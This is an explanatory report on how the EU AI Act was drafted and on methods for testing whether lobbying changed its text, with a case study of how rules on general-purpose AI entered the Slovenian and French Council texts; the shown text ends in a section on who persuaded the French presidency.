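# Which outside interventions changed the text of the EU AI Act

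## How the AI Act was written and who tried to change it

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) regulates the sale and use of artificial intelligence in the European Union. It bans a short list of practices, sets strict requirements for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, and sets separate requirements for companies that build large general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposed the Act in April 2021. EU laws are passed by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which is made up of the member states' governments. They agreed on the Act's content in December 2023, adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world.

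Throughout those years, people outside the three institutions tried to change the wording. They sent position papers, met officials, signed open letters and sometimes drafted replacement clauses. In this report, an intervention is a dated act of this kind. Several organisations have said that their interventions changed the text. Checking such a claim requires knowing which text was open to change in a given month and who could change it.

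### From ethics guidelines to a draft law

Outsiders advised the Commission before it drafted the AI Act. After publishing an AI strategy in 2018, the Commission convened a High-Level Expert Group on AI with 52 members, about half from industry and the rest from universities and civil society. The group published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019. Two months later it recommended new legal safeguards, with a risk-based approach in general and a precautionary one for applications with "unacceptable" risks. Within weeks Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become the Commission's president, promised legislation.

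Yeung was a member of the group and Smuha coordinated it until July 2019, but in *The European Union's AI Act* they do not credit it with the decision to legislate. They write that "we will never know" whether its recommendations were a catalyst. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 divided AI into only two classes, high-risk and not high-risk, and ignored the group's advice on unacceptable harm. Fourteen months later, the Commission's proposal included a class of prohibited uses, as the group had requested, but the sequence alone does not show what changed officials' minds.

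### The legislative procedure

The AI Act, like most EU laws, went through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council examine it separately, and it becomes law only if both adopt the same text. *The ordinary legislative procedure*, a guide by the Council of the EU, describes the Council's side. A working party of national experts goes through the technical points, and Coreper, a committee of the member states' ambassadors, handles the politically sensitive ones. Officials from the member state holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency write the successive compromise texts. Once the governments agree, the Council can adopt a general approach, which sets out its political position before any formal vote.

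In Parliament, a committee, or several jointly, appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's report and leads on the file throughout. Every other political group appoints a shadow rapporteur to coordinate its amendments, as the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* explains. The text a committee adopts usually survives. Between 2019 and 2024, committees adopted 187 mandates for first-reading negotiations, according to Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing by Parliament's research service. Members challenged 20 of them before the full Parliament and lost every time. On the AI Act, the full Parliament itself endorsed the negotiating position.

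Parliament and Council then take their positions into trilogues, closed meetings where they negotiate a common text with the Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, yet Del Monte counts 973 of them in the same five years. The rapporteur leads Parliament's team, and the presidency negotiates for the governments. The Commission's official job is to bring the two sides together, though an expert whom Del Monte cites argued in 2020 that it often fights for its own draft. The negotiators work from a four-column document, with three columns for the institutions' positions and a fourth for the current compromise. Staff handle most technical points in separate meetings, and staff of Parliament and Council also hold bilateral talks.

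Formal votes come last and rarely alter a trilogue deal, so outsiders who want to change the text usually have to act earlier. When the Act was amended in 2026, Parliament voted its own amendments on 26 March, negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, and the Council's representative promised by letter on 13 May to approve it. On 16 June Parliament adopted the agreed text, which replaced the March amendments, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

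### Where an outsider can reach the text

Before the Commission proposes a law, its officials are the people to persuade. They take input from national governments, lobby groups and think tanks (Arda 2024, *Taxonomy to Regulation*). This is probably the easiest stage at which to get a change, because nobody has to reopen a compromise to make it.

Once the proposal is published, a company or campaign group can lobby its own national ministry, whose experts sit in the Council's working party, or the Council presidency. The presidency is an attractive target because a small team of its officials decides what enters the next compromise text, but the team loses that power after six months. Council work on the AI Act passed from Slovenia to France, the Czech Republic, Sweden and Spain before there was a deal.

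Outsiders have more people to approach in Parliament: the rapporteurs, the shadow rapporteurs, and any committee member willing to table an amendment. Parliament also employs few technical specialists, so members and their assistants often learn a subject from the people who lobby them. A member can table an amendment that a lobbyist drafted, with no public sign of who wrote it.

Only the negotiating teams take part in trilogue. Outsiders can still seek influence through national governments, because Coreper can give the presidency new instructions during the talks, as it did on the AI Act in November 2023. Trilogue is also the least documented stage. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of negotiations. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that institutions must properly justify, case by case, any refusal of access to documents from ongoing trilogues. Five years later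 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, opened an inquiry and concluded that the Council and the Commission still applied the exceptions to public access "too broadly", Del Monte reports. Leaks to journalists provide some of the missing information, but evidence of influence is still weakest for the weeks in which negotiators finalised the rules on general-purpose AI. Anyone testing a claim of influence from that period has to rely on comparing dated drafts with dated requests for changes.

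### The versions of the text

Council negotiations began under Slovenia. *European approach to AI* (2024) dates the Slovenian compromise text to November 2021. France circulated several more, the last on 15 June 2022, according to Grayling's *Policy brief on the state of play of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. European Sources Online lists the formal dates from the general approach to publication.

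| Date | Version | Whose text |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Proposal | European Commission |
| November 2021 | Slovenian text | Council presidency (Slovenia) |
| 15 June 2022 | French text | Council presidency (France) |
| 6 December 2022 | General approach | Council, under the Czech presidency |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | European Parliament |
| 28 November 2023 | Council trilogue mandate | Council, under the Spanish presidency |
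| 8–9 December 2023 | Political agreement | Negotiators for Parliament, Council and Commission |
| 12 July 2024 | Published law | Parliament and Council |
| 24 July 2026 | 2026 amendment | Parliament and Council |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its general approach, so the governments had done nearly all their drafting before the release. Parliament took longer, so it had half a year to react.

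Negotiators reached the political agreement after what Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call a 36-hour marathon. The deal settled the substance, but officials still had to finish the wording. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the deal, came out as a "beta version" because the text was not yet available. Parliament approved the finished law on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May.

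The 2026 amendment, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Its main effect was to postpone most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for AI inside regulated products, to August 2028.

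### Regulating uses by risk

The Commission modelled the Act on EU product-safety law, the body of rules that covers toys, radio equipment and medical devices. In that tradition the manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements before selling it. Madiega (2023), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for members of Parliament, describes the proposal as focused on specific uses of AI and the risks that come with them. There are four levels:

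- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act prohibits the practice. Social scoring is one example, and scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database is another. The original law had eight such bans, and the 2026 amendment added a ninth, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.
- **High risk.** A high-risk system is one whose use brings the Act's heavier duties. Examples are software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan.
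- **Limited risk.** Providers and users owe people certain information.
- **Minimal risk.** The Act adds no specific obligations.

The Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk, and it cited this estimate in response to criticism that it was over-regulating a young market.

This scheme depends on what the Act calls the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The intended purpose of a CV-sorting program is easy to establish. Its maker sells it for ranking job applicants, and employment is on the high-risk list, so the duties for high-risk systems apply.

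A large language model can also rank CVs, but it can draft letters and write code too, and its developer may not have declared any of these as its purpose. Without a declared purpose, the classification has no basis, as Gstrein and colleagues point out. The 2021 proposal dealt with such models only in passing. A company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model carried the legal duties, while the model's developer merely "should cooperate, as appropriate". The Commission assumed that the company building the tool could get whatever information it needed. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, officials were mostly thinking of narrow models, such as those trained to classify images or text.

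Much of the later dispute is about whether that assumption holds when the model is very large and belongs to another firm. A toolmaker can test its own product, but it cannot easily find or fix a flaw in another firm's training data. But a model's developer cannot foresee every use of a general model, and most uses are harmless, so applying high-risk duties to the model itself would burden many activities that the Act otherwise leaves alone.

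### General-purpose models and the systemic risk tier

Lawmakers eventually added a second scheme that applies to models, alongside the first, which applies to uses. *Article 3*, reproduced as amended on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A general-purpose AI *system* is a product built on such a model, such as a chatbot.

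Parliament's term for roughly the same thing was "foundation model". The term came from the research literature, where it means a model trained on very large amounts of data and then adapted by others to many tasks. Parliament's text of June 2023 defined both foundation models and general-purpose AI systems. The final law dropped the term "foundation model".

Developers of general-purpose models must document them and pass information to the companies that build on them, though the Act exempts most free and open-source models from these two duties. Developers of models in the systemic risk tier must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and secure the models against theft and attack. A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises whenever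 the leading models improve.

The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developers used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, so the threshold measures the total computing work used in training. A developer can contest the classification by showing that its model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology develops.

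"High-risk" and "systemic risk" are easy to confuse. A small, crude program can be high-risk because it screens job applicants, while a general-purpose model can be in the systemic risk tier because of its capabilities, even if no one uses it for hiring.

### Who tried to change the text

**US technology firms**, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, build many of the models at issue. They argued for putting the heavier duties on companies that apply a model to a sensitive use rather than on the model's developer.

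**European start-ups** entered the debate late. The most important were Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which opposed binding rules on foundation models in 2023, arguing that the rules would handicap Europe's own developers.

**Governments and international bodies** include France, Germany and Italy, which challenged Parliament's approach to general-purpose AI in the autumn of 2023. Member states act both inside and outside the formal process, since their diplomats negotiate in the Council while their ministers publish papers and lobby other capitals in their own name. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, had no formal role in the process but had already written a definition of an AI system.

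**Rights organisations**, notably the European Digital Rights (EDRi) network, objected that a product-safety law did too little for people subject to AI decisions. They wanted more bans and stronger protection of fundamental rights.

**AI safety researchers** worry mainly about dangers from the most capable models. The most visible group in Brussels was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In a position paper for the trilogue (cited by Gstrein and colleagues), it asked lawmakers to count foundation models and generative AI as general-purpose AI, both in the definitions and in the resulting duties.

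## How to tell whether an intervention changed the text

An intervention changed the text of the AI Act if the text would have been different without it. Nobody can see what lawmakers would have written otherwise, so the evidence is always indirect. If a company asks lawmakers to delete a clause and the next draft omits it, the company may have caused the deletion, but the drafters may also have had their own reasons or received the same request from other groups.

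Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, sorts the research on lobbying into three approaches: comparing the outcome with what each group wanted, asking people which groups had influence, and tracing the decision step by step. He argues that comparing outcomes tends to overestimate influence and that tracing tends to underestimate it.

### Comparing requests with results

The closeness of the match between a group's demands and the final text is called preference attainment. More careful versions also record where the decision-makers started. In a study that Dür describes, Schneider and Baltz took 15 Commission proposals and scored each group by how far its national government moved towards it:

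score = |group's ideal − ministry's first position| − |group's ideal − final national position|

If a rule's strictness is rated from 0 to 10, a firm might want a 2 while its ministry moves from 7 to 5. The gap between them shrinks from 5 to 3, so the firm scores 2 points. A firm that wanted a 5 would also score 2 points, even if it never contacted the ministry, because its gap shrinks from 2 to 0.

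Researchers can apply this approach to many laws at once. It can also pick up secret lobbying, since a successful secret request still affects the outcome. But a group gets credit for every change that happened to suit it, and sometimes a common cause produces both the request and the change. For example, ChatGPT's release alarmed both legislators and campaigners, so a campaigner who asked for rules on large models in early 2023, and then saw such rules in Parliament's text, may have had no influence on them.

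Another error is to credit a group with persuading officials who already agreed with it. *David and Goliath* (Ruohonen, 2019), a study of privacy lobbying, notes that lobbyists tend to avoid legislators they know to be unfriendly. A sympathetic amendment can therefore follow a meeting that changed nobody's mind. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026), a study of public comments on US rules, similarly cites a warning that a rule which suits a group is not by itself proof of regulatory capture.

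Scores also depend on the baseline. According to *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014), assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers consider a "reversion point", roughly what would apply if lawmakers adopted nothing new. A company that wanted light rules lost ground in 2024 compared with having no AI law, but it may have gained compared with Parliament's position of June 2023.

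Influence can also be hard to see in the outcome. A group that stopped a clause from getting worse looks as if it lost. Another group may lose on 80% of its requests but win on the 20% it cared about, which Dür thinks should count as considerable influence.

### Asking the people involved

Researchers can instead ask lobbyists about their own influence or their rivals', or ask outside experts. This takes few resources, and a well-informed person may know about phone calls and dinners that left no record. But this method measures perceptions of influence, and many respondents have a reason to slant their answers.

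Lobby groups have members and donors to satisfy, so those that succeed tend to claim credit. Others play down their success to avoid provoking a counter-campaign. Officials usually deny that anyone outside influenced them. Rivals' accounts are no more reliable. In work on EU trade policy, Dür and a co-author found that non-governmental organisations attributed great influence to business, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organisations. Outside experts may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

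An organisation's announcement that it changed the AI Act is a self-report. It is useful mainly as a lead, because it gives a clause and a date that a researcher can check against the drafts.

### Process tracing and its four tests

In process tracing, a researcher examines one case closely and asks what evidence one would expect to find if each possible explanation were true. For lobbying, this means finding out what a group wanted, what it did, whom it reached, how those people responded and what the text said afterwards. The method suits a single law with many dated drafts. It also lets the researcher consider rival explanations directly, which is difficult when comparing hundreds of cases.

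Its main weakness is that evidence can be missing. If a lobbyist and a minister talked in private, a strict researcher finds a gap in the chain and may wrongly conclude that nothing happened. The size of an effect is also hard to judge. Dür cites an oil companies' forum that opposed an EU compensation fund for oil spills. The EU did not create the fund, yet the researcher studying the case judged the forum not particularly influential, because its influence "only touched upon technical questions". Many disputes over the AI Act were technical too, and a few words in a definition can decide who has to comply.

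*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sets out four tests, adapted from work by the political scientists Van Evera and Bennett. The tests differ in how much a researcher learns from finding the evidence and from failing to find it.

- **Straw-in-the-wind test.** The evidence makes a claim somewhat more or less plausible and settles nothing. An example would be a meeting between a lobbyist and a rapporteur a month before the rapporteur changed a clause.
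- **Hoop test.** A true claim has to pass, so failure eliminates it or nearly does. A request must come before the change it supposedly caused. Passing proves little, because plenty of ineffective groups also ask in good time.
- **Smoking-gun test.** The evidence would be very surprising if the claim were false, so finding it strongly supports the claim. An official's email that pastes a group's unpublished wording into a draft would qualify. Its absence does not clear anyone, since most officials do not leave such emails around.
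- **Doubly decisive test.** The evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Single pieces of evidence this strong are rare in social science, though several weaker ones may together do the same work.

Collier illustrates the tests with a Sherlock Holmes story about a murdered racehorse trainer. One suspect, Simpson, carried a possible murder weapon, so he passes a hoop test and remains a suspect. But Simpson is timid, and the killer struck a savage blow. If a timid man could never strike such a blow, Simpson fails a hoop test and is innocent. If a timid man is only unlikely to strike one, Simpson's timidity is a straw in the wind. How much his timidity counts as evidence depends on what the detective already knows about timid men.

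The same care applies to wording in the AI Act that matches an outside group's text. During work on the EU's data protection law, a project called LobbyPlag tracked amendments that members of Parliament had copied from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and privacy groups, according to Ruohonen. Copying on that scale is close to proof of who wrote an amendment, but it doesn't show whether the amendment survived committee and trilogue. Two texts can also match because both drew on the same source. Parliament took "foundation model" and most of its definition from a Stanford University paper, so a group's use of the term in early 2023 doesn't by itself show that the group influenced the text.

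Rival explanations can be compatible. The *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier’s 2011 Process Tracing Article* (2019) draws on work by Zaks, who distinguishes several ways this can happen. For example, a government may have wanted a weaker rule for its own reasons and also taken the exact wording from a company.

### A worked example

A researcher can put the tests into numbers with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a trade association says that its letter caused the Council presidency to add an exemption. Before looking at the drafts, the researcher gives this claim a probability of 0.3. She then finds an odd phrase from the letter in the new draft.

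She estimates that such a phrase would appear with probability 0.6 if the letter was the cause, since officials often reword what they borrow. If the letter was not the cause, she puts the probability at 0.1, since both sides might have copied an older document. Then:

- Claim true and phrase present: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- Claim false and phrase present: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- Probability of the claim, given the phrase: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07) = 0.72

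Now suppose she starts again from 0.3 and looks for a dated request from before the presidency changed its draft. If the association caused the change, she would expect to find one with probability 0.95 rather than 1, because the request might have been made only by phone. If it did not, she would still expect to find one with probability 0.6, because many groups wrote early. She finds none. The chance of that is 0.05 if the association caused the change and 0.4 if it did not, so the new probability that it did is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.28), or about 0.05.

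The table applies the same calculation to all four tests. The figures for the straw-in-the-wind and doubly decisive tests are again only illustrations.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Claim's probability if the evidence turns up | Claim's probability if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
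| Smoking-gun | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

All these inputs are judgements, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the odd phrase was common enough in Brussels to appear with probability 0.3 when the claim is false, the posterior drops from 0.72 to 0.46. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives guidelines and caveats for this kind of calculation. The calculation is probably most useful here because it requires the researcher to write down how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, a step that people who already believe an explanation tend to skip.

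Evidence from a single source should also count only once. Two independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the odd phrase, would raise the probability from 0.3 to about 0.94. But if a lobbyist claims success in a press release and then repeats the claim in an interview, the interview adds almost nothing.

Missing evidence matters only if someone would probably have recorded it. Suppose a meeting with a national ministry would leave a findable record 30% of the time if the claim is true, and a similar record would exist 20% of the time if it is false. Finding no record then lowers the probability of the claim only from 0.30 to 0.27.

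### The records and their gaps

Dated drafts are the best evidence, because they show when the wording changed. The Council restricts access to some of its working documents during negotiations and releases them later. Until then, outsiders depend on leaks to journalists, and the date of a leak may not show when the wording changed.

*Byte by byte*, a November 2023 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, shows why press reports can be a poor guide to when an idea first arose. On 17 October 2023 the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate tier for the most capable foundation models. Microsoft had already sent governments a paper, dated 13 October, that asked for rules on "only the most capable category of models". A researcher who dated the idea from the press report might credit Microsoft with inventing the tier.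 The Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That is plausible, but Google had already asked in early September for rules on only the most capable models, and only when companies used them for high-risk purposes.

Freedom-of-information requests produce some of the most useful documents. Both the Microsoft paper and the Google one became public this way. The Swedish government released lobbying papers from the trilogue period, and Corporate Europe Observatory published them. They include a 134-page document from Meta, laid out like the negotiators' four-column table, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column where the negotiators would put their compromise. A document like this is useful for testing claims because it ties a request to a particular article. It shows what Meta wanted and how much work it put in, but finding out whether Meta got any of it requires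 comparing the document with later drafts.

The Commission also has to answer such requests, and it has released minutes of meetings with companies. Members of Parliament do not have to disclose their meetings this way, so their conversations are much harder to reconstruct.

People requesting trilogue documents can rely on the General Court's 2018 ruling against blanket refusals. The European Ombudsman has also asked Parliament to consider publishing these documents without waiting for requests. Even with full access, the negotiators' table shows a compromise but not necessarily who first suggested it.

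The EU's Transparency Register lists organisations that lobby the institutions, with their budgets and stated goals. It is better evidence of resources than of influence. Ruohonen used it to compare groups with an interest in privacy and found that business and civil society groups had similar resources on average, but business had far more in total. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the tech sector's lobbying budgets rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. But *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) points out that organisations supplied most of the register's information voluntarily, with little oversight, and that the register makes it hard to tell which laws or MEPs an organisation targeted.

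Suresh and colleagues tried to get around this by using software to match lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches. The matches were considerably better than chance at predicting which members and groups had retweeted each other. The researchers caution that a match shows similar views but does not by itself show influence.

Interviews can fill some gaps, particularly on why officials chose one wording over another. But people misremember, reading later knowledge back into earlier events and turning loosely connected events into a neat story. Commission officials in Brussels are usually the easiest to reach, so a study built on convenient interviews will lean towards the Commission's version.

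Lobbying of national governments is the least visible kind. A company's request can pass from a ministry in its home country to the Council presidency without appearing in any EU register, and Dür warns that researchers who start from EU registers will overlook national channels. Disclosure also varies with each country's rules and habits. Sweden's release shows what companies sent to Sweden, but little about what officials heard in Paris or Berlin.

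### The meeting counts for 2023

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament had listed for 2023. It used data that the transparency project Parltrack collected on 12 October, so the count omits the last two months of negotiation. It also omits meetings that members did not list or whose descriptions did not mention AI. Since 2019 Parliament had required only members in certain key positions, such as rapporteurs, to list their meetings.

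Of the 277 meetings, 185 (two-thirds) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56% in 2019–2022. Civil society groups had about 10%, down from 13%. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most meetings, and OpenAI, a newcomer, had seven.

Members held 225 of the meetings before Parliament voted on its position in June, including 67 in March, the busiest month. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings that month, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each. *通用人工智能监管决策研究* (王, 2025), another study of the Act, cites the Observatory for a total of 287 meetings that year, but the Observatory's own page gives 277.

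Industry's share was higher among senior Commission officials, who held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them (87%), civil society groups had 12, and academics or research institutes had one. Google had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff. Any figure for the corporate share therefore needs a note on which officials' meetings it covers.

These numbers are good evidence of unequal access but much weaker evidence of influence. Lobbying peaked in March 2023, for example, when Parliament's two rapporteurs were proposing to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. That proposal gave companies an urgent reason to ask for meetings and may have caused the peak. In June Parliament dropped the high-risk label for general-purpose AI as a whole and adopted new binding duties for foundation models.

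Corporate Europe Observatory treats the June text as a lobbying success because Parliament retreated from the March proposal, while 王 treats it as a failure because it was stricter than the Council's position of December 2022. Both describe the drafts accurately but use different baselines, so counting meetings cannot resolve the disagreement. A researcher would need to know why the rapporteurs changed their proposal, and the meeting lists are at best weak evidence of that.

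The Observatory also has an interest in the answer. It wants lawmakers to keep big technology companies at a distance, as they do with tobacco companies, and evidence of corporate capture helps that campaign. That is a reason to check its verdicts against the drafts, as one would check a company's claim that it had no influence, but not a reason to distrust the papers it published, which anyone can read.

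### Academic studies of the AI Act

The strongest existing study is about what groups wanted. In the peer-reviewed article *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) used responses to the Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper. Of the 1,216 responses, they kept 505 after removing those from anonymous respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU. For each respondent, they averaged six answers about the dangers of AI and six about mandatory requirements, on scales from 1 to 5.

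Every type of group favoured regulation, though business somewhat less than the others. On mandatory requirements, business scored 4.18, academic institutions 4.54 and non-governmental organisations 4.72. Technology companies did not differ significantly from other businesses on this measure. The gap between business and the other groups was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

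Tallberg and colleagues did not test whether any of these groups changed the law, but their results make some claims of influence less impressive. Support for all six requirements, including mandatory human oversight, was consistently high. If a group asked for human oversight and later found it in the Act, many others had supported it too.

*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, compares the Act that lawmakers adopted in 2024 with responses to the same consultation. Lake sorts respondents by their beliefs and finds that the resulting camps cut across industry, civil society and public authorities. Beliefs about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility are more visible in the final law than broad statements about values or strategy. Lake's proposed explanation is that officials can more easily use ideas that already look like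 enforceable rules.

Lake says this is not a causal account of influence, but the filter is still a useful rival explanation. If officials favour workable clauses regardless of who sends them, a well-drafted request is more likely to resemble the final text, and that resemblance is weaker evidence of the sender's power.

Palmiotto's *The AI Act Roller Coaster* (2025), an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, uses process tracing to follow how the protection of fundamental rights changed across the drafts. According to 王's summary, Palmiotto finds that the three institutions had different preferences, that protection rose and fell between versions, and that the final law protected rights less effectively than expected. Because it focuses on the institutions, the article is more useful for dating changes than for attributing them to outsiders.

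For the rules on general-purpose AI, the most direct attempt to trace outside influence is 王's undergraduate thesis at Peking University. It compares the texts of June 2022, December 2022, June 2023 and December 2023 with company position papers, released minutes and press reports. It concludes that European start-ups, working through their home governments, influenced the outcome more than the large US companies did. A reader of Parliament's meeting lists would not have expected this, since the thesis finds three meetings there for Mistral AI and few for other European AI start-ups. But the start-ups' influence would have passed through national ministries, where the records are thinnest, so the conclusion needs support from the timing and wording of the governments' own papers. The thesis does not cover the technical drafting that followed the political agreement of December 2023.

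## How general-purpose AI entered the Act

In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) writes that the Future of Life Institute and others warned in August 2021 that the Commission's proposal "had no answer to general-purpose AI". In his account, ChatGPT only made the problem "politically impossible to ignore" almost 16 months later. Uuk is the institute's head of European policy and research, and its profile of him says he "contributed to shaping" the Act's rules on general-purpose AI and systemic risk.

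### The consultation of summer 2021

The Commission invited comments after publishing its proposal. In its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August, the Future of Life Institute objected to sorting AI systems by the purposes their makers declare. It wanted a "complete risk assessment of all of an AI system's intended uses", and of foreseeable misuses. According to *Literature note on Future of Life*, a summary of the paper, the institute's example was GPT-3, a text model released by OpenAI in 2020, which had produced sentences linking Muslims to bombs and murder. The institute developed its position with AI researchers and think tanks, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*.

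Six days later a group of academics, most of them at Cambridge centres that study the long-term effects of AI, published a more precise account of the problem. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) described a company that adapts a general language model for legal or healthcare decisions. They could not tell from the proposal whether that company or the model's original developer had to meet the high-risk requirements, and they warned that this uncertainty could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to work out how to regulate high-risk uses of such systems "before these systems become more dominant in the market", but did not propose a way to do so.

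Business groups also objected to how the proposal divided responsibility, but they wanted a different change. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a corporate-backed think tank, had complained on 29 July that the definition of "provider" was too broad, arguing that "not every organisation can or should shoulder the same obligations" (CIPL, 2021).

### What the Slovenian text did

Slovenia's presidency circulated its compromise text on 29 November 2021. Kutterer writes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that this text "explicitly excluded" general-purpose AI. Uuk writes that it suggested general-purpose AI "might need its own treatment", and describes it as the earliest hint of a gap in the Act's structure.

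The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) added an Article 52a, under which selling or using a general-purpose system did not by itself bring the system under the Act. If another company gave the system a regulated purpose, such as screening job applicants, or built it into a regulated product of its own, that company became the provider and took on the provider's duties. The original developer had only to "cooperate, as appropriate", and this appeared only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles.

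Kutterer is right about the effect. Slovenia did treat general-purpose AI separately, as Uuk writes, by exempting it. This settled, in favour of the original developers, the uncertainty that the Cambridge group had pointed out. Observers understood this at once. Open Future published a note titled *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) the same day. Uuk was also critical at the time. In the June 2022 opinion piece *The EU AI law will not be future-proof unless...*, Shrishak and Uuk (2022) wrote that the first compromise text "still fails to address the harms arising from these systems".

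The presidency gave its reasons in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021). A general-purpose system might be built into someone else's product, and its developer might then have little or no influence over whether the product complied. This argument for sparing the developer is much closer to CIPL's complaint than to either of the August submissions.

Slovenian officials wrote that they had based their draft on written comments from 18 governments and on discussions in the Council. Some governments had noticed parts of the problem. In the Council's table of comments from 17 governments, Belgium pointed out that companies can repurpose AI systems. It also asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier should be responsible for reducing risks, and worried that contracts might push all the responsibility onto the user. Belgian officials may have picked this up from outsiders,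 but the comments show that the subject could have reached the Slovenian text through ministries, without safety researchers. If the August submissions did help bring the subject to the drafters' attention, the drafters did the opposite of what the submissions asked.

### The French reversal

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022. On 13 May, it circulated the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), which replaced Article 52a with three new articles, 4a to 4c. Its consolidated text followed on 15 June.

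These articles applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Almost any large language model met that condition, since it could be used to rank CVs. The developer had to meet many of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, training data, technical documentation and cybersecurity. It also had to give the companies building on its system the information they needed to comply. France left out the requirements for logging and human oversight.

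These duties had two large exceptions. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt, and any other developer could avoid the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. US technology companies still opposed the duties.

In the same month, the Future of Life Institute published its own draft articles. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) describes the French presidency as still reviewing governments' comments, so the institute probably wrote it before seeing the French text.

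| | Slovenia, November 2021 | Future of Life Institute, May 2022 | France, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition depends on | What the system is able to do | What the system is able to do, including unintended purposes | What the provider intends it to do |
| Developer's duties | Cooperation, in a recital only | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, other high-risk requirements as far as possible | Selected high-risk requirements, if high-risk use is possible |
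| Who checks compliance | Nobody | An independent assessor | The developer |
| Opt-out | Not needed | None | Exclude high-risk uses in the instructions |
| Small firms | Exempt like everyone else | No exemption | Exempt |

The similarities between the two texts are not evidence that the institute shaped the French presidency's plans. Both definitions list nearly the same functions, from image and speech recognition to translation, but the institute had borrowed that list from the Council's Slovenian recital of November 2021. Both sets of articles are also numbered 4a to 4c, because the institute had heard that the French presidency was thinking of moving the Slovenian article to position 4a and drafted accordingly. The shared numbering is therefore good evidence that the institute was well informed about the presidency's plans.

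The differences count against a strong claim of influence. Since August 2021 the institute had argued against relying on what a provider intends, yet France made intention the core of its definition. France also chose self-assessment where the institute wanted an outside check. The closest match is on misuse. The institute wanted developers to assess foreseeable misuse, and France required them to act when they learned of "statistically significant trends" of it. Even here, both probably drew on product-safety law, which commonly uses the idea of reasonably foreseeable use, as the institute pointed out.

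### Who persuaded Paris

The French presidency said it aimed to divide responsibility fairly between the developers of general-purpose systems and the companies that build on them. It did not credit any outside group or particular government.

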